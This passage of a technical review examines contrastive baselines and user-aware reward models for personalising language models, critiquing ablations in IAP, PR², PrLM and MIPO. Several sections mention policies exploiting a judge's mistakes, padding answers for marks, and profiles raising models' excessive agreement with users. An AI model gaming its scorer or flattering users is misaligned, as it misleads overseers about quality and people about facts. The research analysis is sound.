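3. The policy rewrites its answer in light of the critique, and the scorer marks the new version.
4. PPO trains on all the original answers and a random half of the rewritten ones. Because the policy wrote the latter from a different prompt, the loss reweights them and limits the weights.

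The critique in the restaurant example was that the Tesla, the servo motors and the closing notice should be cut. The next table compares three versions of the training, each with six answers per question.

| Training | Win rate against GPT-4o, adjusted for length | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scorer | 51.8% | 995 |
| Scorer that writes critiques | 59.5% | 409 |
| The same, with rewritten answers | 64.1% | 447 |

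The untrained model won 31.2%. With 300 test questions, each win rate has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the gain from the rewritten answers in particular could be partly due to chance. The drop in length is too large to be due to chance. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full method reached 76.8%, compared with 61.6% for ordinary PPO.

Tests on fixed pairs showed little of the difference between the scorers. At 14 billion parameters, the scorer that writes critiques chose the answer people preferred 80.6% of the time, and the ordinary scorer did so 78.7% of the time. At 7 billion, the two were equally accurate. A repaired scorer therefore has to stay reliable while a policy trains on its scores, and accuracy on other models' answers can't show whether it will.

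### Two ways to build a user-aware scorer

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a scorer that infers what the user wants before it scores any answers. It uses the question and some of the user's earlier choices between answers to write a short description of the user that fits the current question, then a list of weighted criteria, and finally a score for each answer.

Training has three stages. The scorer first imitates worked evaluations written by OpenAI's o3. GRPO then rewards it for choosing the answer the user preferred, and gives a smaller reward for evaluations that reflect preferences the user has stated. The last stage uses a growing share of difficult pairs and rewards only the correct choice.

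The 8-billion-parameter P-GenRM predicted 72.7% of users' choices on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and 65.3% on PRISM. An ordinary Bradley–Terry scorer fine-tuned to the same population's overall preferences reached 67.2% and 63.3%. Knowing about the individual user therefore seems to add about 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 on PRISM, though the methods also differ in other ways.

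Zhang and colleagues also tried to reduce noise by averaging 32 runs of the scorer, which raised accuracy by 2.9 and 2.3 points. Averaging removes only errors that vary between runs, so most of the scorer's mistakes must recur each time. Combining sixteen runs with eight scores based on similar users' preferences did slightly better, at 75.9% and 68.1%. But with sixteen similar users, accuracy fell just below that of a single run, which is the familiar problem of replacing one person's preferences with other people's.

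On LaMP-QA, P-GenRM's rankings of six models' answers had an average correlation of 0.638 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.619 for the much larger Qwen3-235B. With only six models to rank, swapping two adjacent models in one of the three domains would account for that difference.

*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler method. GPT-4o-mini answered 10,000 questions twice, once with a description of the user and once without it, and the scorer learned to prefer the first answer. PrLM's profile-blind scorer learned from the same kind of pairs. Tao and colleagues also used general helpfulness data and tested their scorers on cases that people had labelled. The table shows accuracy on questions written for particular users, before and after adding the persona pairs to the helpfulness data.

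| Scorer | Easy cases | Medium cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.6% → 85.9% | 61.6% → 68.3% | 54.7% → 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.6% → 88.7% | 64.3% → 71.2% | 62.7% → 64.8% |
| Gemma-2B | 71.7% → 88.5% | 64.2% → 71.5% | 57.3% → 61.0% |

The easy cases compare an answer that fits the user with one that is more general or doesn't fit. In the hard cases, the two answers differ only slightly in how personal and helpful they are. Most of the improvement came on the easy cases, so the scorers seem to have learned mainly to tell personalised text from generic text.

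The training pairs never include an answer written for somebody else, so a scorer can fit them by giving higher scores to answers with personal details, whether or not those details match the user. Using answers written for other users as the rejected ones, as Nam and colleagues did in one version of MIPO, would remove this shortcut.

### When people prefer the generic answer

Training on such pairs also assumes that the personalised answer is better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested that assumption with 87 people, who supplied recent questions from their own ChatGPT accounts, along with personal facts and events. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered each question twice, once with relevant memories and once without. The participants made 821 usable judgements about which answer they would rather receive.

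| Instruction for using memories | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if they would clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Under the middle instruction, a rule that always labels the personalised answer as better would be wrong in 52% of the cases where people had a preference. The figure could differ for everyday questions, because the researchers kept only the 15 pairs per person in which the memories had changed the answer most. Preferences also varied by model, with people preferring Claude's answers with memories by 48% to 37% and Gemini's answers without them by 60% to 31%.

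Automatic scorers chose the answer with memories much more often than people did. On 291 pairs where people had a clear preference, a language-model judge predicted their choice 59.6% of the time and ready-made scorers 58.8%, even though both could read the memories. A scorer trained on the participants' own judgements reached 72.8%. It compares the two answers on features such as how relevant the memories are and whether an answer makes unwarranted assumptions about the person. The accuracy of such a scorer is limited because ten participants who repeated their judgements three days later favoured the same answer only 68% of the time.

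Benchmarks find larger problems, partly because their designers choose questions where personal information shouldn't matter. *OP-Bench* has 1,700 questions that test for irrelevant personal references, repetitive answers and excessive agreement with the user. Adding a memory system lowered models' scores by 26% to 61%. Filtering or compressing the memories helped a little but often made useful personalisation worse.

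*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* tested 13 models on 3,000 cases, with and without a user profile and retrieved conversations. With this information, scores fell by an average of 46% for avoiding irrelevant personal references, 42% for including useful options and 62% for resisting excessive agreement. The drop in useful options is the most worrying for personalisation, because these are options useful to that particular user. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of them without the profile and 34% with it. Adding a profile also lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by up to 4.3%.

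When Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to consider first whether it needed the personal information, its score for avoiding irrelevant references rose from 16 to 91 out of 100, but the share of useful options it included rose only from 31% to 39%.

The evidence on factual accuracy is mixed. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), a small language model simulated a user who learned facts by talking to a larger one. The small model's accuracy afterwards was 10.5% lower on average when the larger model was personalised. But *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalisation made little difference on law and philosophy questions. When the user stated an opinion, models' accuracy fell by 14 to 15 points without personal information and by 15 to 16 points with it.

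### What a similarity penalty does to a correct answer

Suppose Ana asks how much of a common painkiller she can safely take in a day. The rubric for her question has three points: the daily limit, the time between doses, and which other medicines to avoid. The intent-free answer covers all three very well and scores 1. Nothing in Ana's profile changes the correct advice, so a good answer will be much the same.

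The table applies IAP's reward to three possible answers, using invented similarities, $\lambda = 0.5$ and no length penalty. The last column rescales the similarities with a floor of 0.85, as in the earlier example.

| Answer | Rubric score | Similarity | Reward | Reward with rescaled similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Correct, with remarks about Ana's job | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
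| Remarks about her job, vague on other medicines | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.65 |

The plain answer never scores highest. With raw similarities, the top score goes to the answer that adds irrelevant remarks, because they don't lower the rubric score and they make the text less like the baseline. With rescaled similarities, even the answer with the vague warning overtakes the plain one. The penalty applies equally to all shared content, even though the plain answer and the baseline agree here because both are right.

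Some personal facts should change the answer, such as having liver disease or taking another medicine that contains the same drug. A style preference shouldn't remove a warning, but *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that stored style preferences did remove safety information from later answers. Adjusting for the personal facts and dropping a warning would both make the answer less like the baseline, and only a scorer that can assess the medical question can distinguish them.

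Developers could avoid some of these cases by applying the contrast only to suitable questions. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) excludes translations, reformatting tasks and questions with a single correct answer from its personalised data. *The Personalization Paradox* (2025) suggests switching personalisation off when exact wording or compliance with rules matters. Such a filter would exclude the painkiller question, but also the version in which Ana's liver disease matters.

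### Can a baseline teach a model not to personalise?

Supporters of baselines can reply that comparing the two answers shows when personalisation does harm. If the intent-free answer scores 1 and the personalised one 0.83, the model should have answered without personalising. PR² includes a non-personalised baseline for this purpose, since its policy can choose not to search the profile.

Only some rewards let the model learn this. The next table shows how each one scores a plain answer that is as good as the baseline when no better answer exists.

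| Reward | Treatment of the plain answer |
|---|---|
| Score minus the intent-free score | Competes on its ordinary score, because the baseline cancels |
| PAR | Earns about 0.5, more than any worse answer |
| IAP's shortfall alone | Keeps its full score |
| IAP's similarity penalty | Loses reward for resembling the baseline |
| RECIPE's threshold | Earns a penalty for making no progress |
| Score with the user minus α times the user-blind score | Loses α times its value to people in general |
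| MIPO | Becomes less likely, because training always rejects answers written without the user's context |

Subtraction, PAR and the shortfall all allow a plain answer. Subtracting the user-blind score does so only if $\alpha$ is small. IAP combines a term that allows plain answers with a similarity penalty that discourages them. Without the penalty, IAP would be better at learning when not to personalise, but it would have no way to break ties.

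The policy also has to write plain answers now and then. As with PR², if all five answers in a group use Ana's profile and score below the intent-free one, the policy doesn't learn from the comparison to answer plainly. Training on the intent-free answer as well would help, and the weighting that Zhu and colleagues use for rewritten answers could be adapted for this.

All of this assumes that the scorer gives the plain answer a higher score when it is better. The automatic scorers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often gave higher scores to personal answers that people didn't want, and with such a scorer the baseline would lose comparisons it should win. LaMP-QA's judge has a milder version of the problem, since irrelevant remarks about Ana's job don't lower the score and the two answers tie. A penalty for unnecessary personal material would break that tie in favour of the plain answer,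 whether or not training used a baseline.

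## When a baseline helps: trials with and without it

The papers on IAP, PR² and PrLM each report a trial that removes the contrast, and average scores fall in all three. These results suggest that baselines help, but a baseline that cancels out in training can't explain a gain. A higher score also may not mean a better answer, because scorers often give higher scores to personalized answers that people don't want. The trials also don't show which comparison answer works best.

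### Do the gains come from the contrast?

Amirizaniani and colleagues trained IAP with and without its contrast on six models. They had already run the same kind of trial for PR², removing the non-personalised baseline. The table gives average rubric scores on LaMP-QA. "Untrained" means the starting model with no information about the user.

| System and model | Untrained | Trained without the contrast | Trained with it | Gain from the contrast |
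|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAP, Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.3827 | 0.4180 | 0.4497 | 0.0317 |
| IAP, Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.4160 | 0.4124 | 0.4565 | 0.0441 |
| IAP, Gemma3-12B, instruction-tuned | 0.5458 | 0.5424 | 0.5789 | 0.0365 |
| IAP, Gemma3-12B, base | 0.5362 | 0.5555 | 0.5853 | 0.0298 |
| IAP, Mistral-Small-24B, instruction-tuned | 0.5193 | 0.5322 | 0.5950 | 0.0628 |
| IAP, Mistral-Small-24B, base | 0.5255 | 0.5678 | 0.6065 | 0.0387 |
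| PR², Qwen2.5-3B | 0.3362 | 0.4387 | 0.4812 | 0.0425 |
| PR², Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3782 | 0.4736 | 0.5256 | 0.0520 |
| PR², Gemma3-4B | 0.3750 | 0.4461 | 0.4952 | 0.0491 |

The version with the contrast wins on all nine models, in every domain. If the contrast did nothing and each model were an independent coin toss, nine wins out of nine would happen about once in 500 tries. The models come in families, so their results aren't fully independent, but luck is still a poor explanation. However, the gains would also be this consistent if something were wrong with all the runs that lacked the contrast.

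#### IAP's control runs look weak

Without the contrast, IAP trains directly on the rubric score, which is also the test score. Yet after 200 steps of this training, two of the six models, the base Qwen and the instruction-tuned Gemma, scored slightly lower than before training. Across all six, training without the contrast raised the score by 0.017 on average, and adding the contrast raised it by another 0.041.

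This result is strange because a penalty usually lowers the score on the main measure somewhat, since the policy is also being trained toward a second goal. Here, adding the penalty raised the rubric score more than twice as much as training on the rubric score did. PR² without its baseline gained 0.07 to 0.10 with the same number of steps and the same judge, though it could also search the user's profile.

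The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is just as odd. Without the contrast, IAP's average is within 0.001 of fine-tuning's, so IAP's entire lead would have to come from the contrast. When Qiu and colleagues ran IAP with the contrast on four models, it beat fine-tuning by an average of only 0.009.

Poor tuning of the control runs could explain much of this. Amirizaniani and colleagues chose a group size of five with the contrast on, and they don't report trying other sizes without it. Group size affects IAP's score about as much as the contrast does. Using three answers instead of five lowered the score by 0.038 on average, and using seven lowered it by 0.023. In four of those twelve runs, IAP with the contrast scored lower than it had without the contrast at a group size of five.

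The tables also give different overall scores for the base Gemma, 0.5753 in the main results and 0.5853 in the trial of the contrast, because its arts score is 0.4612 in one and 0.4912 in the other. With the lower overall score, the gain on that model shrinks from 0.030 to 0.020.

A bigger discrepancy appears in a separate trial, in which Amirizaniani and colleagues changed the intents given to the trained models at test time. With the intents that IAP inferred, the models averaged between 0.48 and 0.65, which is 0.02 to 0.05 higher than their scores in the main results. The most likely reason is that the prompt changed. If so, rewording the prompt can change the score as much as the contrast can.

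With no intents, the trained models averaged between 0.08 and 0.15. With intents borrowed from another question in the same domain, they reached 0.17 to 0.29. Amirizaniani and colleagues conclude that the models depend on having the right intent. The models do depend on having some intent, but these scores are too low to measure what the intent adds. A generic answer should score about as well as the untrained models, which averaged between 0.38 and 0.55. A model that scores 0.08 covers almost none of the rubric, so it has a more basic problem than a missing intent. The problem may be formatting, because training rewarded only the text inside the answer tags and the prompts in this trial don't ask for tags.

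#### What the contrast might be doing

Amirizaniani and colleagues removed the similarity penalty and the shortfall together, so we can't tell which one produced the gain. They could easily have tested the two separately, because the full formula gives similarity its own weight inside the contrast. Setting that weight to zero would have removed the penalty and kept the shortfall.

The similarity penalty also breaks ties in the rubric score, an effect that has little to do with generic answers. The rubric score is coarse, so all five answers in a group will sometimes tie. If each answer has a 70% chance of getting a question's most common score, all five get it on about 17% of questions. The policy would learn nothing from these groups without the contrast, which separates the tied answers by their similarity to the intent-free answer. Suppose Ana's five answers all score 0.67, and their similarities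 are 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.87. Group normalisation gives them advantages of −1.32, −0.59, −0.22, 0.51 and 1.61. These are full-sized updates, and any positive weight on similarity would produce the same ones.

The contrast could also raise scores by making answers longer. Padding can make an answer less similar to the baseline without losing it marks, and it will sometimes cover a rubric point by chance. One extra mark on about two questions in five would be enough to produce IAP's average gain from the contrast. Amirizaniani and colleagues plot answer length during training, but they don't compare it with and without the contrast.

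#### PR²'s gain is probably real but hard to explain

PR²'s control runs look more reliable. PR² took its search procedure from Search-R1, so the two systems should perform about equally well without the baseline, and their scores differ by no more than 0.006 on any model. This suggests that scores vary little from run to run, at least when averaged over the three domains, and that a gain of 0.04 to 0.05 is more than noise.

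The gain does depend on another setting, the number of the user's posts that PR² retrieves per search, which is normally three. On Qwen2.5-7B, PR²'s score fell from 0.5256 to 0.4592 with one post and to 0.4668 with five. Both are lower than the 0.4736 it scored with three posts and no baseline. As with IAP's group size, the default scored higher than the settings on either side by a surprising margin, and the trial of the baseline used only the default.

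The printed formula lowers every advantage in a group, which on average should teach the policy almost nothing about when to search. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested this kind of shift by replacing the group's mean with a constant, using science questions with answers marked right or wrong. With a constant of 0, training only reinforces correct answers, and with a constant of 1, it only discourages wrong ones. Both versions matched ordinary GRPO in single-attempt accuracy, whether training used 8 examples or 1,024.

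A constant of 1 is close to PR²'s printed formula, which also makes every advantage negative for Ana's question. The science trial therefore makes it less likely that the shift alone produced PR²'s gain, but doesn't rule it out, because the researchers also removed the division by answer length. With that division, a shift can change how long answers are. If PR²'s code instead adds the non-personalised score to the group, the gain could have another cause.

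#### PrLM's personalisation reward

Zhang and colleagues trained PrLM with and without the BERT score that rates how personalised an answer looks. This score varies with the answer, so it doesn't cancel. The table gives word overlap with the user's real text (ROUGE-1, out of 100). The last column shows how much the fully trained model gains from reading the user's profile.

| Task | Untrained, best retrieval | Trained without the personalisation reward | Trained with it | Gain from the reward | Gain from the profile |
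|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 9.9 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| Paper titles | 31.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Tweets | 33.4 | 34.0 | 36.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The reward helps on all three tasks, although a stricter measure, overlap in pairs of words, fell slightly on headlines. If the reward worked by teaching the model to use the profile, we would expect the largest gain where the profile matters most. Measured in points, the gains are larger where the profile matters less. On tweets, which gain the most points, the model does almost as well with five random records from the profile (35.6) as with the five best matches. In relative terms, headlines gained the most, at 9%. Three tasks can't prove much, but the pattern in points is consistent with a scorer that never sees the profile.

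#### Baselines can help for unrelated reasons

Removing a baseline can also hurt for reasons unrelated to generic answers. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses the log-probabilities of a fine-tuned model as a reward and subtracts those of a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning. Removing that baseline often lowered the win rate by 10 to 15 points, because the policy then got a higher reward for stopping early. Log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total.

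A baseline with no comparison answer can also help, just by reducing noise. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) replaces the leave-one-out baseline with one that mixes the average score for a question with the average across questions. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama with a learned scorer, the new baseline did better on three chat benchmarks.

*From Correctness to Preference* (2026) is closer to personalisation. It trains agents to make decisions for particular users and calibrates their rewards against a user-specific anchor. Dropping the anchor but keeping the separate rewards gave worse results. But so did every other change to the reward that the researchers tried, so the anchor may not be especially important.

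#### A trial that would separate the explanations

The next table sets out seven versions of the reward that developers could train on one model, with everything else held fixed.

| Reward | What a gain over the rubric score alone would mean |
|---|---|
| Rubric score alone | – |
| Rubric score minus the intent-free score | Noise between runs, since group normalisation removes the baseline |
| Rubric score with the shortfall | Extra penalties below the baseline help |
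| Rubric score with the similarity penalty | Differing from the intent-free answer helps |
| The same, using the intent-free answer to another question | Breaking ties or changing length helps, whatever the comparison answer |
| PR²'s printed formula | Shifted advantages help |
| The same, with baselines shuffled between questions | The shift helps even when the baseline belongs to another question |

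Plain subtraction is a useful control because we know it should have no effect. If it appears to raise the score by 0.03, the trial can't detect a real gain of that size.

The shuffled versions use a control from *One Offset, Two Directions* (2026), which sorts a model's attempts at a problem into subgroups and adjusts the baseline for each. When the researchers shuffled the adjustments among the subgroups, scores on all four benchmarks were lower than with no adjustment. The benefit therefore depended on matching each adjustment to its subgroup. None of the personalisation trials has a control like this.

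Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.028, which makes a gain of 0.04 unconvincing. Averaging five runs of each version reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.013, and requires 35 runs for the seven versions. Developers should tune the group size as carefully for the version that uses the rubric score alone as for the others.

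### Which comparison answer works best?

#### One sample or several

Shen and colleagues varied the number of answers that the starting model writes for each question. The table compares their contrastive model with PPO. The first three columns give its lead in the human-assisted evaluation, and the last three give its win rate according to UltraRM.

| Baseline answers | Harmlessness, lead | Helpfulness, lead | Summaries, lead | Anthropic conversations, win rate | Summaries, win rate | PKU conversations, win rate |
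|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 49.2% | 74.0% | 51.4% |
| 3 | 11.7 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 52.4% | 81.0% | 51.4% |
| 5 | 17.7 | 18.5 | 28.0 | 54.4% | 80.0% | 51.8% |

Two of the leads on summaries may have the wrong sign. Shen and colleagues report gains of 3 and 15 points with one and three answers, but their win and loss rates give losses of that size. They most likely swapped the win and loss columns, because the contrastive model clearly wins on the same task when UltraRM is the judge. The UltraRM figure of 80% with five answers also disagrees with the 74% in their main results.

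More answers should help at first and then matter less. Suppose the policy still writes like the starting model, and its scores for a question have variance $\sigma^2$. With $k$ independent baseline answers, the average squared contrastive reward is

$$\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac{1}{k}\Big),$$

which is $2\sigma^2$ with one answer, $1.33\sigma^2$ with three and $1.2\sigma^2$ with five. Most of the available improvement comes from the first few answers. The helpfulness results follow this pattern. So do UltraRM's average scores, which rise on every dataset from one answer to three and then dip slightly with five. The human-assisted samples are small, so differences of a few points mean little.

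Shen and colleagues also sorted questions by how well the starting model had scored on them. In all three datasets, contrastive rewards brought larger improvements on the low-scoring questions. Some of that difference would appear even without training, because the starting model happened to write bad answers to some of those questions and new answers would score higher. The fair test is whether contrastive rewards beat PPO by more on hard questions than on easy ones.

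That is plausible where training compares rewards across questions, since a per-question baseline then corrects for difficulty. GRPO would gain much less.

#### No context or another user's context

MIPO trains on pairs of answers, and Nam and colleagues tried three ways to write the rejected answer. The model could answer the same question with no context, answer it with another user's context, or answer a different prompt. The win rates count ties as wins and are averaged over the three datasets.

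| Model | Prompting only | Rejected: different prompt | Rejected: another user's context | Rejected: no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.6 | 85.2 | 84.6 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.4 | 86.9 | 87.4 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.3 | 51.5 | 57.9 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.9 | 63.2 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0 | 71.4 | 70.0 | 71.4 |

Leaving out the context worked better than using another user's context in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The margin was 12 points on the smallest Qwen model but only 1.4 on the largest, where Nam and colleagues ran each version once.

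The two contrasts reward different things. Let $\bar p(y\mid x)$ be the probability of an answer averaged over users' contexts. The reward that MIPO learns when it leaves out the context splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,c)}{\bar p(y\mid x)} + \log\frac{\bar p(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The first part on the right measures how well an answer fits this user, and MIPO learns it when it uses another user's context. The rest measures how much an answer looks like it was written for some user, no matter which one. PrLM's profile-blind scorer learns this second quantity.

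Suppose Ana and Tom are the only users and the starting model writes three kinds of answer with these probabilities.

| Answer | With Ana's context | Average over both users | With no context | Reward against no context | Reward against another user's context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of options (suits Ana) | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.51 |
| Diagnosis (suits Tom) | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.69 | −1.10 |
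| General list | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −1.39 | 0 |

Both contrasts rank the comparison first for Ana. But the contrast with no context also ranks Tom's diagnosis well above the general list, although the list is worth three times as much to her. The contrast with another user's context ranks the list above the diagnosis.

Leaving out the context may have done better in the trials partly because the judge gave general answers low marks. Many of the contexts are also broad preferences, such as liking a warm tone, that other users may share. In that case, the rejected answer can be as good for the user as the chosen one, and the model learns little from the pair.

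*Less Is Personal* (2026) makes two comparisons to choose which records from a user's history to put in the prompt. It measures how much a set of records raises the probability of the user's real text compared with no records, and how much more each record helps than a matched record from somebody else. The second comparison is needed because any record can help as an example of the task. A set gets credit for being specific to the user only if it also beats having no records, so a set that lowers the probability can't earn that credit just because other people's records lower it more. A training reward could combine the two baselines in the same way.

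#### Too weak, too strong or out of date

IAP's shortfall affects training only when some answers in a group beat the baseline and others don't. For MIPO, a weak comparison answer makes the pairs too easy to tell apart. Using answers to a different prompt as the rejected answers seems to have had this problem on the two smaller Qwen models, where it improved on prompting by only 4.2 and 0.3 points. A model can tell such pairs apart by topic alone, so it doesn't need to learn anything about the user.

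If the comparison answer is too strong, the rejected answer in a MIPO pair can be better than the chosen one, which trains the model to prefer the worse answer. Using a stronger model to write the baseline would also confound the comparison, because the policy could lose to a better-informed answer even if its own suits the user better.

A frozen baseline falls behind as the policy improves, but for IAP this is probably a minor problem. Its models finished 0.03 to 0.08 above their untrained scores, which is less than half a mark on a question with three rubric points. The intent-free score should therefore still lie within the range of scores in many groups at the end of training. PR² improved by 0.12 to 0.15, so its baseline would have gone out of date sooner.

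Shen and colleagues suggest refreshing the baseline with a second round of training, in which the policy from the first round writes the baseline answers. That is reasonable for general helpfulness, but it would probably fail for IAP. The trained IAP models scored 0.08 to 0.15 without their intents, so the baseline answers they write that way could be so poor that nearly any answer would beat them. Developers could instead fine-tune a separate model to write good answers without inferring intent, and update it between rounds.

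#### A trial of comparison answers

To compare baselines fairly, developers should keep the reward formula fixed and change only the comparison answer. That answer could come from the frozen model with no context, the frozen model with another user's context, a refreshed model with no context, or a stronger model. The formula must be one where the baseline affects training, such as the shortfall or MIPO's pairs. With plain subtraction, GRPO would cancel out all four baselines.

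The test should also measure how well answers fit the user. A judge could score each answer on the asker's rubric and on the rubrics of other people who asked similar questions. If a baseline raises both scores equally, it has made answers better in general, but if it raises the asker's score more, the policy has learned to tailor its answers. Based on how MIPO's reward splits, training against another user's context should do better on this test than on Nam and colleagues' judge.

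### Do the scores reflect what users want?

The trials differ in how far their test scores are independent of the training signal.

| System | Source of the training signal | Source of the test score | Human judgements of the answers | Control for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAP | Qwen2.5-32B, using the user's rubric | The same | None | None |
| PR² | Qwen2.5-32B, using the user's rubric | The same | None | None |
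| PrLM | Word overlap and a BERT scorer | Word overlap | None | None |
| MIPO | The starting model's own answers | A larger model, usually from the same family | None | None |
| Contrastive rewards | A scorer trained on each dataset | GPT-4, two outside scorers and people | Yes, where GPT-4 had no clear preference | An instruction to ignore length, for conversations |

#### When the same judge trains and tests

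Runs with and without the contrast use the same judge for training and testing, so this setup doesn't automatically favour the contrast. However, the contrast could change which of the judge's mistakes the policy exploits. The similarity penalty pushes the policy away from its starting style, and the judge may score some of the new styles too highly.

The judge's average error on answers that deliberately avoided the rubric was 0.27, more than six times IAP's average gain from the contrast. A small change in how often the policy receives undeserved partial marks could therefore produce the whole gain.

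Testing on a different benchmark isn't enough to fix this. The benchmark from Ma and colleagues uses the same judge and the same three domains as LaMP-QA, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses would do well there too.

Shen and colleagues have the most independent tests, but even their outside scorers aren't fully separate. UltraRM and PairRM were trained on UltraFeedback, a collection that includes most of the data in the three datasets Shen and colleagues used for training. They regard this overlap as a strength because it makes the scorers accurate on these tasks, but it also means the scorers may share some errors with the training scorer.

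#### Length and unwanted detail

Length is the easiest alternative explanation to test, but none of the four personalisation trials tests it. IAP and PR² cap outputs at 2,048 tokens, which still allows one version to write twice as much as another. MIPO's published examples suggest that length may matter there too. In one, the untrained model answered in a single sentence, while the trained model wrote a long paragraph.

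A better test score would also penalise unwanted personal detail. Zhu and colleagues instruct their scorer to do this. For personalisation, an answer gets −1 if it should have used personal information and didn't, −2 if it forces in something unrelated, and as low as −5 if it piles up irrelevant references to the user. For helpfulness, it loses up to 3 extra points for long digressions. An answer with no personal detail therefore scores higher than one with clumsy personal detail, which LaMP-QA's rubric doesn't penalise.

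#### Asking the users

Only Shen and colleagues' trials used human judges. Three annotators voted on each pair of answers, and the researchers accepted an annotator's work only if it matched known correct judgements more than 90% of the time. These precautions make sense for judging whether an answer is harmful or a summary is accurate, but an annotator who has never met Ana can't tell whether she wanted a comparison of her options.

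Only the person who asked a question can settle which answer serves them better. Developers could recruit people to submit questions they really have, along with a description of their situation that the policies never see. Each person would then compare two answers in random order, one from a policy trained with the contrastive baseline and one from a policy trained without it, and could call them equal. Both answers should stay within the same word limit. A judge from another model family should compare the same pairs, using the person's description.

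The trial would have to be fairly large. If people prefer the contrastive policy's answers 55% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting that preference requires about 780 judgements, not counting ties. A 60% preference requires about 190. Several judgements from one person provide less information than the same number from different people. Some participants should repeat their judgements later to show how stable they are.

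The trial should also include questions to which everyone needs the same answer, such as the safe dose of a painkiller. A contrast that works should make people happier with answers to questions like Ana's and make no difference on these. If the rubric scores rise but the people who asked show no preference, the policy has probably learned more about what the judge rewards than about what its users want.
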